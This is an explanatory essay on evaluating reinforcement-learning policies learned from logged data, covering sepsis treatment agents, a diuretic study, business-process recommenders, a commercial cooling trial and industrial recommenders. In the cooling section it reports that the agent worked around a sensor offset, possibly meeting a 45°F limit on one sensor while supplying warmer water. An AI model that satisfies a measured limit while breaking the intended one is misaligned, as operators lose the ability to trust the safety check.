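A model-based estimate uses the whole log. The researcher fits a model of what follows each action, then calculates how well the new policy would perform in that model. The result varies less from sample to sample, but any mistake in the model carries over into the estimate.

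Doubly robust estimates combine the two approaches. They start from the model's prediction and correct it with the weighted errors that the model makes on logged cases. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all cases of

prediction for the new policy's action + w × (actual outcome − prediction for the logged action)

Suppose doctors give a drug to a random half of patients. The model predicts that 80% of patients would survive with it, but 70% of the treated patients survive. Each treated patient has a weight of 2, so the average correction is 0.5 × 2 × (70% − 80%), or −10 points, and the estimate falls to the correct 70%.

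With enough data, a doubly robust estimate is accurate if either the model or the logged probabilities are correct. But over many steps, its corrections still depend on long products of probability ratios. An unrecorded reason for the doctors' choices can also make both the model and the probabilities wrong.

### Early warnings from sepsis records

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applied these methods to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston hospital. For every four-hour interval, the agent chose one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The agent received a reward only at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative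 if the patient died.

The agent tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors usually treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the log contains poor results for aggressive treatment and almost no examples of minimal treatment. The agent therefore rated treatments that doctors had rarely or never tried above those with known bad results.

Another agent decided when to put patients on a ventilator, and it did so noticeably more often than the doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess ventilation disappeared.

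The advice also depended heavily on how the researchers defined a state. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups of similar readings and learned a policy that treated each group as one state. When they repeated the sorting from four other random starting points, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement was 14%.

Off-policy evaluation could not show which policy was best. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a history that matched the learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 intervals on average, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate was based on a few unusually short stays. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

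By one weighted method, the best policy was never to give fluids or vasopressors. Only patients who had received neither matched that policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

A simpler check that seemed to support the agent was also misleading. Patients died least often when their actual dose was close to the recommended one, but Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the agent's recommendations with random doses or no treatment. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses that doctors gave, and doctors gave those to the sickest patients. A large gap between the actual and recommended doses therefore mostly showed that a patient was very ill.

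### The AI Clinician

Three of that paper's authors also worked on the AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis agent. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented it in November 2018. The team used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, grouped patient data on 48 variables into 750 states, and used the same 25 treatments. The agent gained 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. The team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times so that the agent could not choose treatments doctors had rarely used.

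The AI Clinician was selected from 500 versions of the agent, each built from a random 80% of the admissions and scored on the remaining patients with weighted importance sampling. The selected version had the highest lower confidence limit. Because choosing the best of 500 favours lucky estimates, it was then tested on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. On those admissions, the doctors' policy had a median estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. The AI Clinician would have given less fluid than the doctors, but it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

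The size of this gain is a reason for doubt. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for converting a value into a death rate. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 and stays of about 14 intervals, as in the Boston data, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% that the hospitals recorded. The agent's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%, or less than 8% without discounting. For even the higher figure to be right, better doses of two common treatments would have to prevent more than half of all deaths. Yet the AI Clinician paper notes that 10 to 15 years of work on new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

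To give every patient some weight, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy, which chooses the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the others the remaining 1%. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, a single treatment that differs from the recommendation still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal.

They also reported that patients whose doses matched the agent's had the lowest mortality. The same comparison had favoured random doses in the earlier paper.

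### The objections and the reply

In a critique published early in 2019, Jeter and colleagues pointed out that giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's own evaluations. They also argued that four-hour intervals were too slow for patients whose blood pressure can collapse in minutes, and that nobody had shown how well the 750-state model fitted real patients. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), Jeter's group also suggested that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients, because the usual treatments have consistently low rewards in that group while rare ones may have high but noisy estimates.

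Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to the critics a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that a four-hour time step was "quite coarse", that the agent might have learned some wrong decisions and that it was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly. They also fairly objected that the critics' experiment used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so one badly treated patient in it is weak evidence about the AI Clinician.

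They replied that the method scores the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit in this way, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This shows that the agent did not simply learn to withhold treatment, but the patients whose treatment matched its advice may still have been atypical, as they were in the similar experiment by Gottesman and colleagues.

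They reported that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. But 5% is a low threshold for evaluating a sequence of decisions. If doctors take the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, only 1 patient in 400 receives the recommended action at both of two steps, and only 1 in 8,000 at all of three.

A simulation of 2.5 million patient histories, run to check the model's fit, gave a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the treatments that doctors usually give, so the model could still be wrong about the results of the new policy.

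### How the records shaped the advice

Long recording intervals can hide the reason for a treatment. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 for one hour and 70 for the next three. The four-hour average is 65, a common target for sepsis patients. If the log keeps only that average, it shows a patient with acceptable blood pressure who received a strong drug for no visible reason. If the patient then dies, the drug looks harmful.

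The time stamps can also give the agent information that doctors did not yet have. The AI Clinician's data records each laboratory value at the time staff took the sample, although the result may have arrived hours later.

Missing information about how sick patients are biases the agent against treatment. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that their learned policies avoided aggressive treatment because patients who receive more of it are also more likely to die. They developed a method to reduce this bias, and their agent offers doctors several options and marks those that are rare in the data. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Komorowski and others, 2019) advises readers to ask whether the agent had every variable that influenced the doctors. It gives the example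 that a doctor could not choose a vasopressor dose well without knowing about the patient's heart disease and the past 24 hours.

The AI Clinician, by contrast, recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This may be partly because the researchers left out rare transitions, such as those in which very sick patients went untreated. Similar records led one agent towards minimal treatment and another towards more vasopressors, depending partly on how the researchers prepared the data.

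Inconsistent labels are another risk. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, a widely used vasopressor, in the records of the other hospitals. If a program misses some of these labels, some patients who recovered after receiving the drug will appear to have recovered without it. The researchers excluded hospitals whose records looked unreliable, which removed 331 of 459 intensive-care units. This probably made the remaining data more accurate, but the results may not apply to hospitals that keep poor records.

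Festor, Jia, Gordon and colleagues later used the AI Clinician as a test case for how developers might show that such a system is safe (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022).

### When random treatment beats the doctors

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on the Boston sepsis data to test how much the choice of method matters. They changed several details of the data. For example, their state excluded the fluid given in the current interval, because that fluid is part of the action the agent is supposed to choose.

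In one set of tests, the reward at each step was the negative of an early-warning score for the patient's condition, scaled from 0 to 1, with a further −1 if the patient died. The doctors' actual decisions earned −4.39 on average. The table shows the estimates for seven of the ten other policies; higher is better.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
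| Never give either treatment | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Always give the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Copy the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Random treatment appears better than the doctors by both methods. Always giving the maximum dose is among the worst policies by one method and the second best of the ten by the other. Every policy appears better than the doctors by the doubly robust estimate, even the one that never treats anybody. The estimates cannot be used to distinguish good treatment from bad in these data, so they are not evidence that random doses would save lives.

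The deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network and no pessimism, has the best score in both columns. But its choices hardly ever matched the doctors' (agreement of 0.06, where 1 is perfect), so its estimated score depends on very few matching decisions or on a model's predictions about the rest.

Luo and colleagues recommend that researchers always include random and trivial policies in their comparisons, which takes almost no extra work. If a policy of never treating anyone scores well, researchers know the evaluation is faulty before anyone acts on its results.

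### Leaving most decisions to doctors

Researchers can also make evaluation easier by changing fewer decisions. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) limited the agent to one decision a day, whether to give a loop diuretic. These drugs help the body get rid of excess fluid, and doctors often disagree about when to start and stop them. The researchers used 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan by patients who needed extra oxygen. They trained the agent on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

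PROP-RL repeats the training on ten random divisions of the data and chooses settings, including the definition of the states, that do well across all of them. In states where the choice between the two options seems to make little difference, it leaves the decision to the doctors.

The final policy covered 60 states. It deferred to the doctors in 36 of them and recommended their usual choice in 22. In the other two, it always recommended the drug, which doctors had given only about a third of the time.

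| | All 2019 stays | Stays that included either of the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Estimated death rate, doctors | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated death rate, new policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Reduction in points | 0.52 | 1.58 |
| 95% interval for the reduction | −0.03 to 1.05 | 0.38 to 2.75 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an estimate of similar precision. The values here, 550 and 3,168, are far larger than the 25 matching patients in the early sepsis experiment, though this problem was also much simpler.

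The overall benefit is uncertain, because its interval just includes zero. The estimate amounts to about 35 fewer deaths among 6,805 stays, and about 34 of those come from stays that included the two states in which the policy overruled the doctors' usual choice.

Patients in those states were older than average and had mild kidney problems, which could explain why doctors hesitated to give a diuretic. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who seemed strong enough for it, it would look more effective than it is. Lee and colleagues used 243 features of each patient to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that some confounding may remain.

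The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Without the rule that leaves unimportant decisions to doctors, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data. When they kept that rule but used only one division of the data and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5%, higher than the doctors'. A single training run could easily have produced a harmful policy, or a good one by luck.

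### Recommending the next step in a business process

Companies can use the same techniques to recommend what staff should do next in a case, which researchers call prescriptive process monitoring. These decisions are usually less dangerous than choosing drug doses, but the evaluations are often weaker.

In *An Innovative Data-Driven and Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Abbasi, Khadivi and colleagues (2025) worked with a Canadian energy regulator that reviews applications from oil and gas companies. Its log holds 70,164 events from about 14,000 applications. Each application goes through up to 12 reviews, many of them at the same time. If one reviewer rejects an application, the regulator may have to stop or repeat the other reviews. Some applications went through ten revisions.

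The FORLAPS agent learns which review to do first. It receives a fixed reward for an approval and, for a rejection, a penalty equal to that reward multiplied by the number of reviews already done, so it learns to put the reviews most likely to fail at the start. To get more training data, the researchers altered old cases by shifting time stamps and removing minor steps, and discarded any altered case that broke the regulator's rules.

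They then replayed 15,000 test traces in the recommended order and calculated how much time the regulator would have saved. The two alternatives in the table are a neural network that predicts the next step and its effects, and a method that measures how much the position of each review matters.

| Method | Staff time saved | Time from start to finish saved |
|---|---|---|
| FORLAPS | 31% | 23% |
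| Neural network | 21.5% | 25% |
| Position of reviews | 18% | 24% |

FORLAPS saved the most staff time, but both alternatives did slightly better on total time. This may be partly because FORLAPS puts the reviews in sequence, while the regulator had done many of them in parallel.

No application went through the process in the new order, so the replay relies on durations and verdicts from the old order, which might have been different in the new one. Suppose the safety reviewer rejected an application because of a problem that the land reviewer had found the week before. The replay moves the safety review to the front and counts the land review as saved time. Without the land reviewer's finding, though, the safety reviewer might have missed the problem and approved the application.

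Abbasi and colleagues also report that training on the altered cases improved performance by 44%, measured in Q-values, the agent's own estimates of how well it will do. As the theory of extrapolation error predicts, these estimates can rise because the policy is improving or because the agent is overrating actions with little data, so a rise is not evidence of a better process.

The FORLAPS evaluation compared recommended sequences with real ones from nine public logs, using the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one sequence into another. A good recommendation should be close to cases that ended well and far from those that ended badly. FORLAPS generally did better on this measure than the neural network.

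The measure is unreliable when the outcome depends more on the case than on the steps. One of the logs follows sepsis patients through a hospital, and a good outcome means no return to the emergency room within 28 days. Patients with mild infections probably need fewer tests and return less often. An agent could therefore score well by recommending the short path of a mild case for a seriously ill patient. The researchers say that avoiding the sequence of a bad case does not prove that the recommended sequence is best.

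Bozorgi and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem more directly in *Learning When to Treat Business Processes*. Their agent decides only whether and when to intervene in a case, and it aims for the highest net gain, the benefit of the intervention minus its cost. According to Abbasi and colleagues, the method first uses a causal forest, a large collection of decision trees, to estimate the effect of an intervention on different kinds of case. Each estimate has a confidence interval, and the agent intervenes only where a benefit is likely.

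This is a better target than resemblance to past successes, because intervening in a case that would have ended well anyway gains nothing. But the forest can estimate an effect correctly only if the log records the reasons for past interventions. To train the agent, Bozorgi and colleagues also needed outcomes for actions not taken, which they generated with RealCause. Abbasi and colleagues list inaccuracies in these generated outcomes among the method's limitations.

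### When one log both trains and tests the agent

A simulator built from a log contains the log's mistakes. If researchers use it to judge a policy learned from the same log, the test may confirm the mistakes instead of exposing them.

Luck is one source of such errors. Suppose a state has five rarely used treatments, each with five recorded patients and a true survival rate of 80%. There is an 86% chance that at least one treatment's five patients all survived. The agent will prefer that treatment, and a simulator that counts outcomes in the same records will give it a survival rate of 100%. A simulator built from different patients' records will give it about 80% on average, so testing on separate data largely removes this error.

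The sepsis experiment by Gottesman and colleagues shows how much a model can overestimate the value of a learned policy. On their scale, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which every patient survived after a stay of normal length would be worth about 50. Their model, built from the training data, valued the learned policy at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave in about half the usual time.

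Unrecorded reasons for decisions are harder to deal with, because they also affect separate data from the same process. The table shows what a simulator built from the log in the earlier invoice example would predict. In that example, clerks mostly reviewed invoices that looked suspicious for reasons the log didn't record.

| Policy | Error rate in the simulator | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' usual practice | 6.1% | 6.1% |
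| No reviews | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Review everything | 14.2% | 4.8% |

The simulator reproduces the clerks' results exactly, so it would pass the kind of test that Komorowski and colleagues applied to their sepsis model, but it ranks the two new policies in the wrong order.

RealCause also ranked policies wrongly when De Moor and colleagues trained it on their simulated bank's usual decisions, but not when they trained it on randomised decisions, which don't depend on hidden factors.

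If a policy does badly even in a simulator built on the company's own log, it probably isn't worth trying. The simulator can also show whether a policy would send too many cases to the same clerk. But a good result adds little evidence that the policy's main assumptions are right, because the simulator relies on them too.

### What a trial adds

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) reviews the field and argues that a good score on old records is an early result that doesn't establish better care. Retrospective studies can identify promising treatments, find groups of patients who seem to respond differently, and rule out policies with too little data behind them. They can also show whether a conclusion holds under a different reward formula or on a later year's data. Zhao advises researchers to test on data from later years and other sites because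 a random split of one log hides changes in clinical practice.

The diuretic study shows how this groundwork can reduce the size of a randomised trial. If Lee and colleagues' estimates are right, a trial enrolling all patients would need about 65,000 hospital stays to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 6.2% to 5.7%, at the usual 5% significance level. A trial enrolling only patients who reach the two disputed states would need about 3,700 stays, because the expected fall is larger in this group. The Michigan hospital had 2,152 such stays in 2019 alone.

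Random assignment solves the problem of hidden reasons because, on average, both groups have the same share of frail patients, whether or not anyone recorded frailty. A trial also measures the effects of introducing the system, which old records cannot contain. Doctors may ignore the advice, follow it too readily or tire of alerts. If they follow the diuretic advice only half the time, the benefit is roughly halved and the trial needs more than four times as many patients.

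Advice can influence decisions even when no one accepts it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tests this with critical care physicians, who choose fluid and vasopressor doses from a grid scored by experts. The study distinguishes the plan mentioned in the advice from neighbouring plans and all others. It also compares how often the physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so by always agreeing with the AI. Off-policy evaluation usually scores only the policy of always agreeing.

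Before a full trial, a hospital can use what Zhao describes as silent deployment, in which the system runs on live data but staff do not see its advice. This can reveal that laboratory results arrive too late or that current patients differ from those in the log, without any risk from the system's recommendations, but it cannot show whether the advice helps. For low-risk decisions, such as when to send a reminder, researchers can use a micro-randomised trial, which assigns the action at random each time a decision comes up. This gives many comparisons per person, although usually only of short-term effects.

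The energy regulator could run a trial more easily than a hospital could, by randomly assigning new applications to either the usual order of reviews or the agent's order. But the same staff would handle both groups, so time saved on the agent's applications could speed up those in the comparison group and make the agent look less useful than it is. Randomly assigning whole weeks or offices would reduce this problem but require a longer trial.

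## Deployed controllers and recommenders trained on logs

Some companies have let agents trained on logs run cooling plants, nominate videos for recommendation and set advertising bids. Their published accounts include results from live use, and several describe what was wrong with the data.

### A cooling plant whose settings rarely changed

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give one of the most detailed accounts in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane tested an agent on the plants that chill water for indoor cooling at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and recommended up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was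 the negative of the energy used.

Fixed rules had run the plants until then, and the log covered less than a year. The rules always made the same choice in the same conditions, and many settings hardly changed. A model trained on this log could predict energy use well without using the settings, and early versions often did. An agent can't use such a model to choose settings by their effects.

Suppose the rules run one pump when cooling demand is low and two when it is high. The log then has no record of two pumps at low demand or one at high demand, so it cannot show how much energy the second pump uses.

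Testing the model on unused rows of the log would not reveal this fault, so the researchers took a recorded situation, changed one setting and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one when demand is low, but less when demand is high. The team collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and the log, and used a model's average score on them as the main test for releasing it. To improve this score, they selected 50 of the 176 measurements as inputs. They sometimes accepted larger prediction errors to get a model that responded correctly to the settings.

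The model still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The researchers solved this by training only on data the agent had collected while running the plant, although the old controller had left about ten times as many records. The agent's data covered more settings, partly because the agent spent 5% of the time trying promising settings whose effects were uncertain. But each plant produced only about 300 records a day, and the managers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks.

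The trial is therefore weak evidence that an agent can learn good control from old logs alone, though it better supports the idea that a company can start with a poor log if it can safely collect a better one.

### Faulty sensors and safety limits

The data also had missing values, impossible readings, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one number. Some sensors used different units from the limits their readings were checked against. The team recalculated what it could from other measurements and dropped the rest. It used the faults found at the first site as a checklist for the second, which made cleaning much quicker. During live operation, the software filled short gaps with recent readings, but staff found some faults only by watching the agent closely or after the system had removed it from control.

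The agent learned to work around one calibration error. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the disagreement between the sensors doesn't show which one was wrong. The change was an improvement if the main sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading 2°F too low, the agent was supplying water at 47°F, above the limit, while the sensor showed 45°F.

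To keep the plant safe, engineers and facility managers wrote 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings that would follow. At each step, the agent considered up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and sensor readings for each, and for an upper limit the agent kept a combination only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

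With a limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.6°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.2°F and fails if it is 0.5°F. The agent usually penalised uncertain energy predictions in the same way. This is a form of pessimism, because the networks' predictions tend to differ most where they have little data. It offers less protection against a faulty sensor, since all ten networks learn from the same wrong readings and may make the same error.

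The managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely. Some limits conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action, and others forbade choices that the old controller routinely made. The team worked with Trane to correct these limits. The team also used a hand-written rule to set the number of running chillers, because each chiller had to stay on or off for at least two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

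The old controller remained the default. An operator had to switch the agent on, and the old controller took over again if the agent broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Staff on either side could also stop the agent at any time, and a person then had to switch it back on.

The researchers measured the savings by having the agent and the old controller run each plant on alternate days for three months. They discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. At the site with published figures on the sensor limits, the agent stayed within those limits about as often as the old controller did.

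This is a strong design for a trial in two buildings, and the old controller was a demanding baseline because engineers had tuned it beforehand. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, so three months may not represent a whole year. The team also fixed software during the trial and had no time to test its changes separately, so it is unknown how much of the saving came from discarding the old records.

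### Starting from operators' records

Other industrial projects also train an agent on historical operating records first and then tune it on the plant. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a temperature controller for an industrial dividing-wall column. This type of distillation column has an internal wall that lets one vessel separate a mixture into several products. The operators had worked by hand and tended to change settings in distinct steps, so the agent also chose among separate steps and used a network that retains earlier readings.

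The developers used Cal-QL, a variant of conservative Q-learning designed for agents that train on a log and are then tuned on the live system. Suppose the operators' usual setting is worth 10 points, but the penalty in conservative Q-learning has lowered the agent's estimate to 2. If the agent tries another setting on the plant and earns 5, it will switch to that worse setting. Cal-QL prevents this by stopping the penalty from pushing estimates below the value of a reference policy, such as the operators' own. Bloor and colleagues call the project a success but give no performance figures.

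They also describe an agent that controls acidity in open photobioreactors, which are used to grow algae. It first learned to copy a standard controller, and its developers then tuned it daily on the working system. It kept acidity closer to the target with less adjustment.

Training on logs can improve control even when the logged policy was mediocre. *Controlling partially observed industrial system based on offline* (2025) reports tests at a copper mine on a paste thickener, a tank that concentrates a slurry by letting its solids settle. The controller learned from records of a policy known to be suboptimal, and on the real machine it reduced the error in output concentration by more than 12% compared with the alternatives.

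Data centre cooling is a natural use for these methods because it typically takes 30–40% of a centre's energy. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists limited historical data, unreliable simulators and strict safety requirements among the main obstacles, and builds physical knowledge into the learning method. Researchers have also developed offline methods for coal-fired power units, where operators must keep adjusting the coal supply and air valves to meet demand for power.

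Most of this work has not been deployed in a real plant. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, call real-world deployment rare, especially in chemical processing and power generation. Their study, by Imperial College London and Shell, used a simulated polymer reactor. Agents trained offline tended to settle slightly off target, so the researchers added a second model that adjusts each action before the reactor receives it. They generated the training log using controllers with randomly varied tuning, so its data was more varied than a log from a real plant with one well-tuned controller would be.

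Variety in the logs seems to matter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in simulated buildings that offline agents needed some suboptimal records to learn well (*Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*). The log of a plant that has always run smoothly under fixed rules may therefore be among the least useful for training.

### Why recommenders store probabilities

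In a recommender, software makes every choice and can record how likely each choice was. Suppose a video site has 1,000 visitors, half of them cycling fans. The site shows a cycling video to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, and a cookery video to everyone else. Among those shown the cycling video, 60% of the fans and 10% of the others watch it.

| Visitors | Shown the cycling video | Watched it | Stored probability | Watched ÷ probability |
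|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fans | 450 | 270 | 0.9 | 300 |
| 500 others | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 275 | | 350 |

Of the 500 visitors in the raw log who were shown the cycling video, 275 watched it, which gives an estimate of 55% for all visitors. Dividing each viewing by its stored probability gives 350 out of 1,000, or 35%, which is the correct figure if everyone were shown the video.

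This works even if the log doesn't record who the fans are, because the stored probability reflects whatever the recommender knew about each visitor. It removes the kind of confounding that made invoice reviews look harmful. Clerks can't provide this probability, since nobody knows how likely clerk 17 was to hold a particular invoice.

The method works only if the logged choices were partly random. If the site never showed the cycling video to the others, the estimate would fall to 30%, and no one could tell from the log that their viewings were missing. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers always make the same choice in the same conditions. Any record where the new policy would choose differently then gets a weight of zero, so the cooling plants' old logs could not have been used this way.

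*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Facebook's Horizon platform, which stores a probability and the available actions each time it decides whether to send a notification. Q-learning then takes its maximum only over those actions. Horizon stores separate business measures instead of a single reward, so developers can correct the reward formula without collecting a new log. They estimate a new policy's value from the log, then release the policy to a fraction of users and retrain it daily. In live comparisons, the new policy performs about as well as the old system at first and improves as its own decisions enter the training data.

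YouTube trains one of its recommendation agents on choices that earlier recommenders made, giving each choice the same kind of weight as in off-policy evaluation. The agent nominates candidates from a catalogue of millions of videos, and a separate program ranks them along with candidates from other sources. Without the weights, the agent would tend to favour whatever the old recommenders had shown most. If they showed a video 1 time in 1,000 and the new policy would show it 1 time in 100, each record of that video being shown counts ten times.

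According to the survey's detailed account, YouTube estimates these probabilities with a second neural network because some of the old recommenders were not random or were outside the team's control, although the survey's summary says YouTube logs them. Errors in the estimates carry over into the weights. Very large weights also make training erratic, so YouTube capped them at about 20. When the team raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, watch time fell by 0.52%.

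Correcting the bias in the log nearly tripled the agent's nominations of videos outside the historically top ranks, but did not significantly change watch time, the result the company was measuring. Adapting the method to lists of videos raised watch time by 0.85%. Adding training data from the 5% of traffic where the choices were partly random raised it by only 0.07%.

Stored probabilities also help less when each decision affects the next. The survey includes a simulation of a shop that offers discounts to a stream of customers. Customers come to expect discounts, and the best of the six policies tested offered none. In one log, the shop had chosen every discount at random. The log contained many full-price offers, but nearly all of them went to customers who already expected a discount. A model fitted to this log ranked the six policies no better than chance (its rank correlation with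 the true order was −0.04).

When the log instead combined runs from seven past pricing policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. One of those policies rarely offered discounts, so the log recorded how customers behave when they don't expect any. A company whose branches have long followed different rules may therefore have a more useful log than one that randomised individual decisions for a month.

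### When early results shrank

The survey describes several systems whose first results were better than later ones.

| System | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, advertising bids | Gain above 0.5% in a simulator | Gain of 0.16–0.17% in live tests |
| YouTube, video compression | 6.3% less data on test videos | 4% less on part of live traffic |
| Alibaba, advertising bids | 35% more sales per unit of cost, 10 advertisers | 6% more, 1,000 competing advertisers |
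| Alibaba, stock control | Stock held 9.5 days less in a pilot | 1–2 days less after full rollout |

The Meta case is the clearest disagreement between offline and live results because the developers had an unusually good log. Meta's bidding rule is a formula with about two dozen adjustable numbers. For two weeks, the company randomly raised or lowered bids on part of its traffic, usually by less than 5%. This reduced performance by about 0.5% and produced 1.2 billion records. The developers then used a form of conservative Q-learning to improve the numbers. Even with so much data, training became unstable when they weakened the penalty on unfamiliar bids.

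They used a simulator to help choose the final version, and it overestimated the gain about threefold. The live gain was 0.17%, still enough to repay the cost of the experiment in about six weeks on the same share of traffic.

Alibaba's two advertising results come from live tests. The first ten advertisers bid on different keywords, so their agents did not compete. When a thousand advertisers used the same method, their agents bid against one another and most of the gain disappeared. Logs from before the rollout could not have shown this, because the agents were not yet competing. Giving the agents a shared reward for total sales raised the gain to 13%.

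Alibaba hand-picked the products for the stock-control pilot. It also measured the full rollout differently, against a simulation of the old system, so the choice of products may not explain the whole drop. The two compression results are also only loosely comparable because the videos differed. All four later results were still positive, but a company is less likely to publish one that turned negative.

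### Keeping the old system around the agent

According to the survey, companies that use reinforcement learning in production confine it to one component and keep the rest of the system. The ride-hailing company DiDi uses it to estimate how much future income a driver can expect in each location. A conventional algorithm then matches drivers with passengers every two seconds. In Alibaba's inventory system, the agent sets a target stock level, and a formula subtracts the stock already on hand or on order to determine how much to order.

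This restraint probably explains the lack of reported harm better than good data does. In the cooling trial, the log was narrow, sensors failed and early models ignored the settings they were supposed to choose, but the limits and the old controller reduced the damage a bad recommendation could do. When YouTube loosened its cap in a test, watch time fell by half a percent, but other programs still nominated and ranked videos. None of these accounts compares the same agent with and without its safeguards, so this explanation is an inference.

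Better data may have more influence on how much an agent improves. Horizon's policies improved as they collected their own data, and Meta accepted tradeoffs to get more varied data. The cooling agent's savings also grew during the trial, although Luo and colleagues say software fixes and autumn weather could be partly responsible.

Alibaba's formula makes sensible orders more likely, but the agent can still set an absurd target. A firm limit protects only against harms that someone thought to measure. YouTube's account, for example, reports no explicit limits for safety, quality or diversity. An invoice agent restricted to payments under €500 could still pay a fraudulent supplier 200 times, losing up to €100,000, unless someone also limits the total.

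A staged rollout, which starts with a small share of cases, reveals common faults much sooner than rare ones. If a company with 100,000 invoices a year gives an agent 1% of them for a month, the agent handles about 83. If 1 in 10 of its decisions is wrong, the company will almost certainly notice. If 1 in 1,000 causes an accident, the company has only an 8% chance of seeing one that month. A large platform can collect millions of decisions from the same share of its traffic, so staged rollouts are far more informative for recommenders than for most offices.

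### Failures and missing cases

None of the deployments described here has a documented accident or large loss that investigators traced to a bad log. This is weak evidence of safety. Even if ten such systems were a random sample of all deployments, zero failures among them would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, by the calculation used earlier for the clerks' shortcut.

The systems are also far from a random sample, because the survey looked for ones that had reached production and relies mainly on papers by the companies that built them. Companies have little reason to write a paper about an agent they abandoned because their records were useless, and they have an incentive not to disclose losses.

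Published reports do describe smaller problems. The cooling model ignored its settings because its log was narrow, but the team found and corrected the problem. The system also removed that agent from control because of faulty live data. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) cites a field study in which a learned controller's performance declined as conditions changed, which is a case of drift.

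Their review also shows that little of the research reaches real equipment. Of 28 studies on controlling data centres, 18 used only simulation and five reached physical hardware or a working facility. One person classified each study from its abstract, so the counts are approximate. The researchers also cite a review in which reported energy savings from machine learning ranged from 2% to 89%, but the studies used such different baselines that these figures cannot show which method works best.

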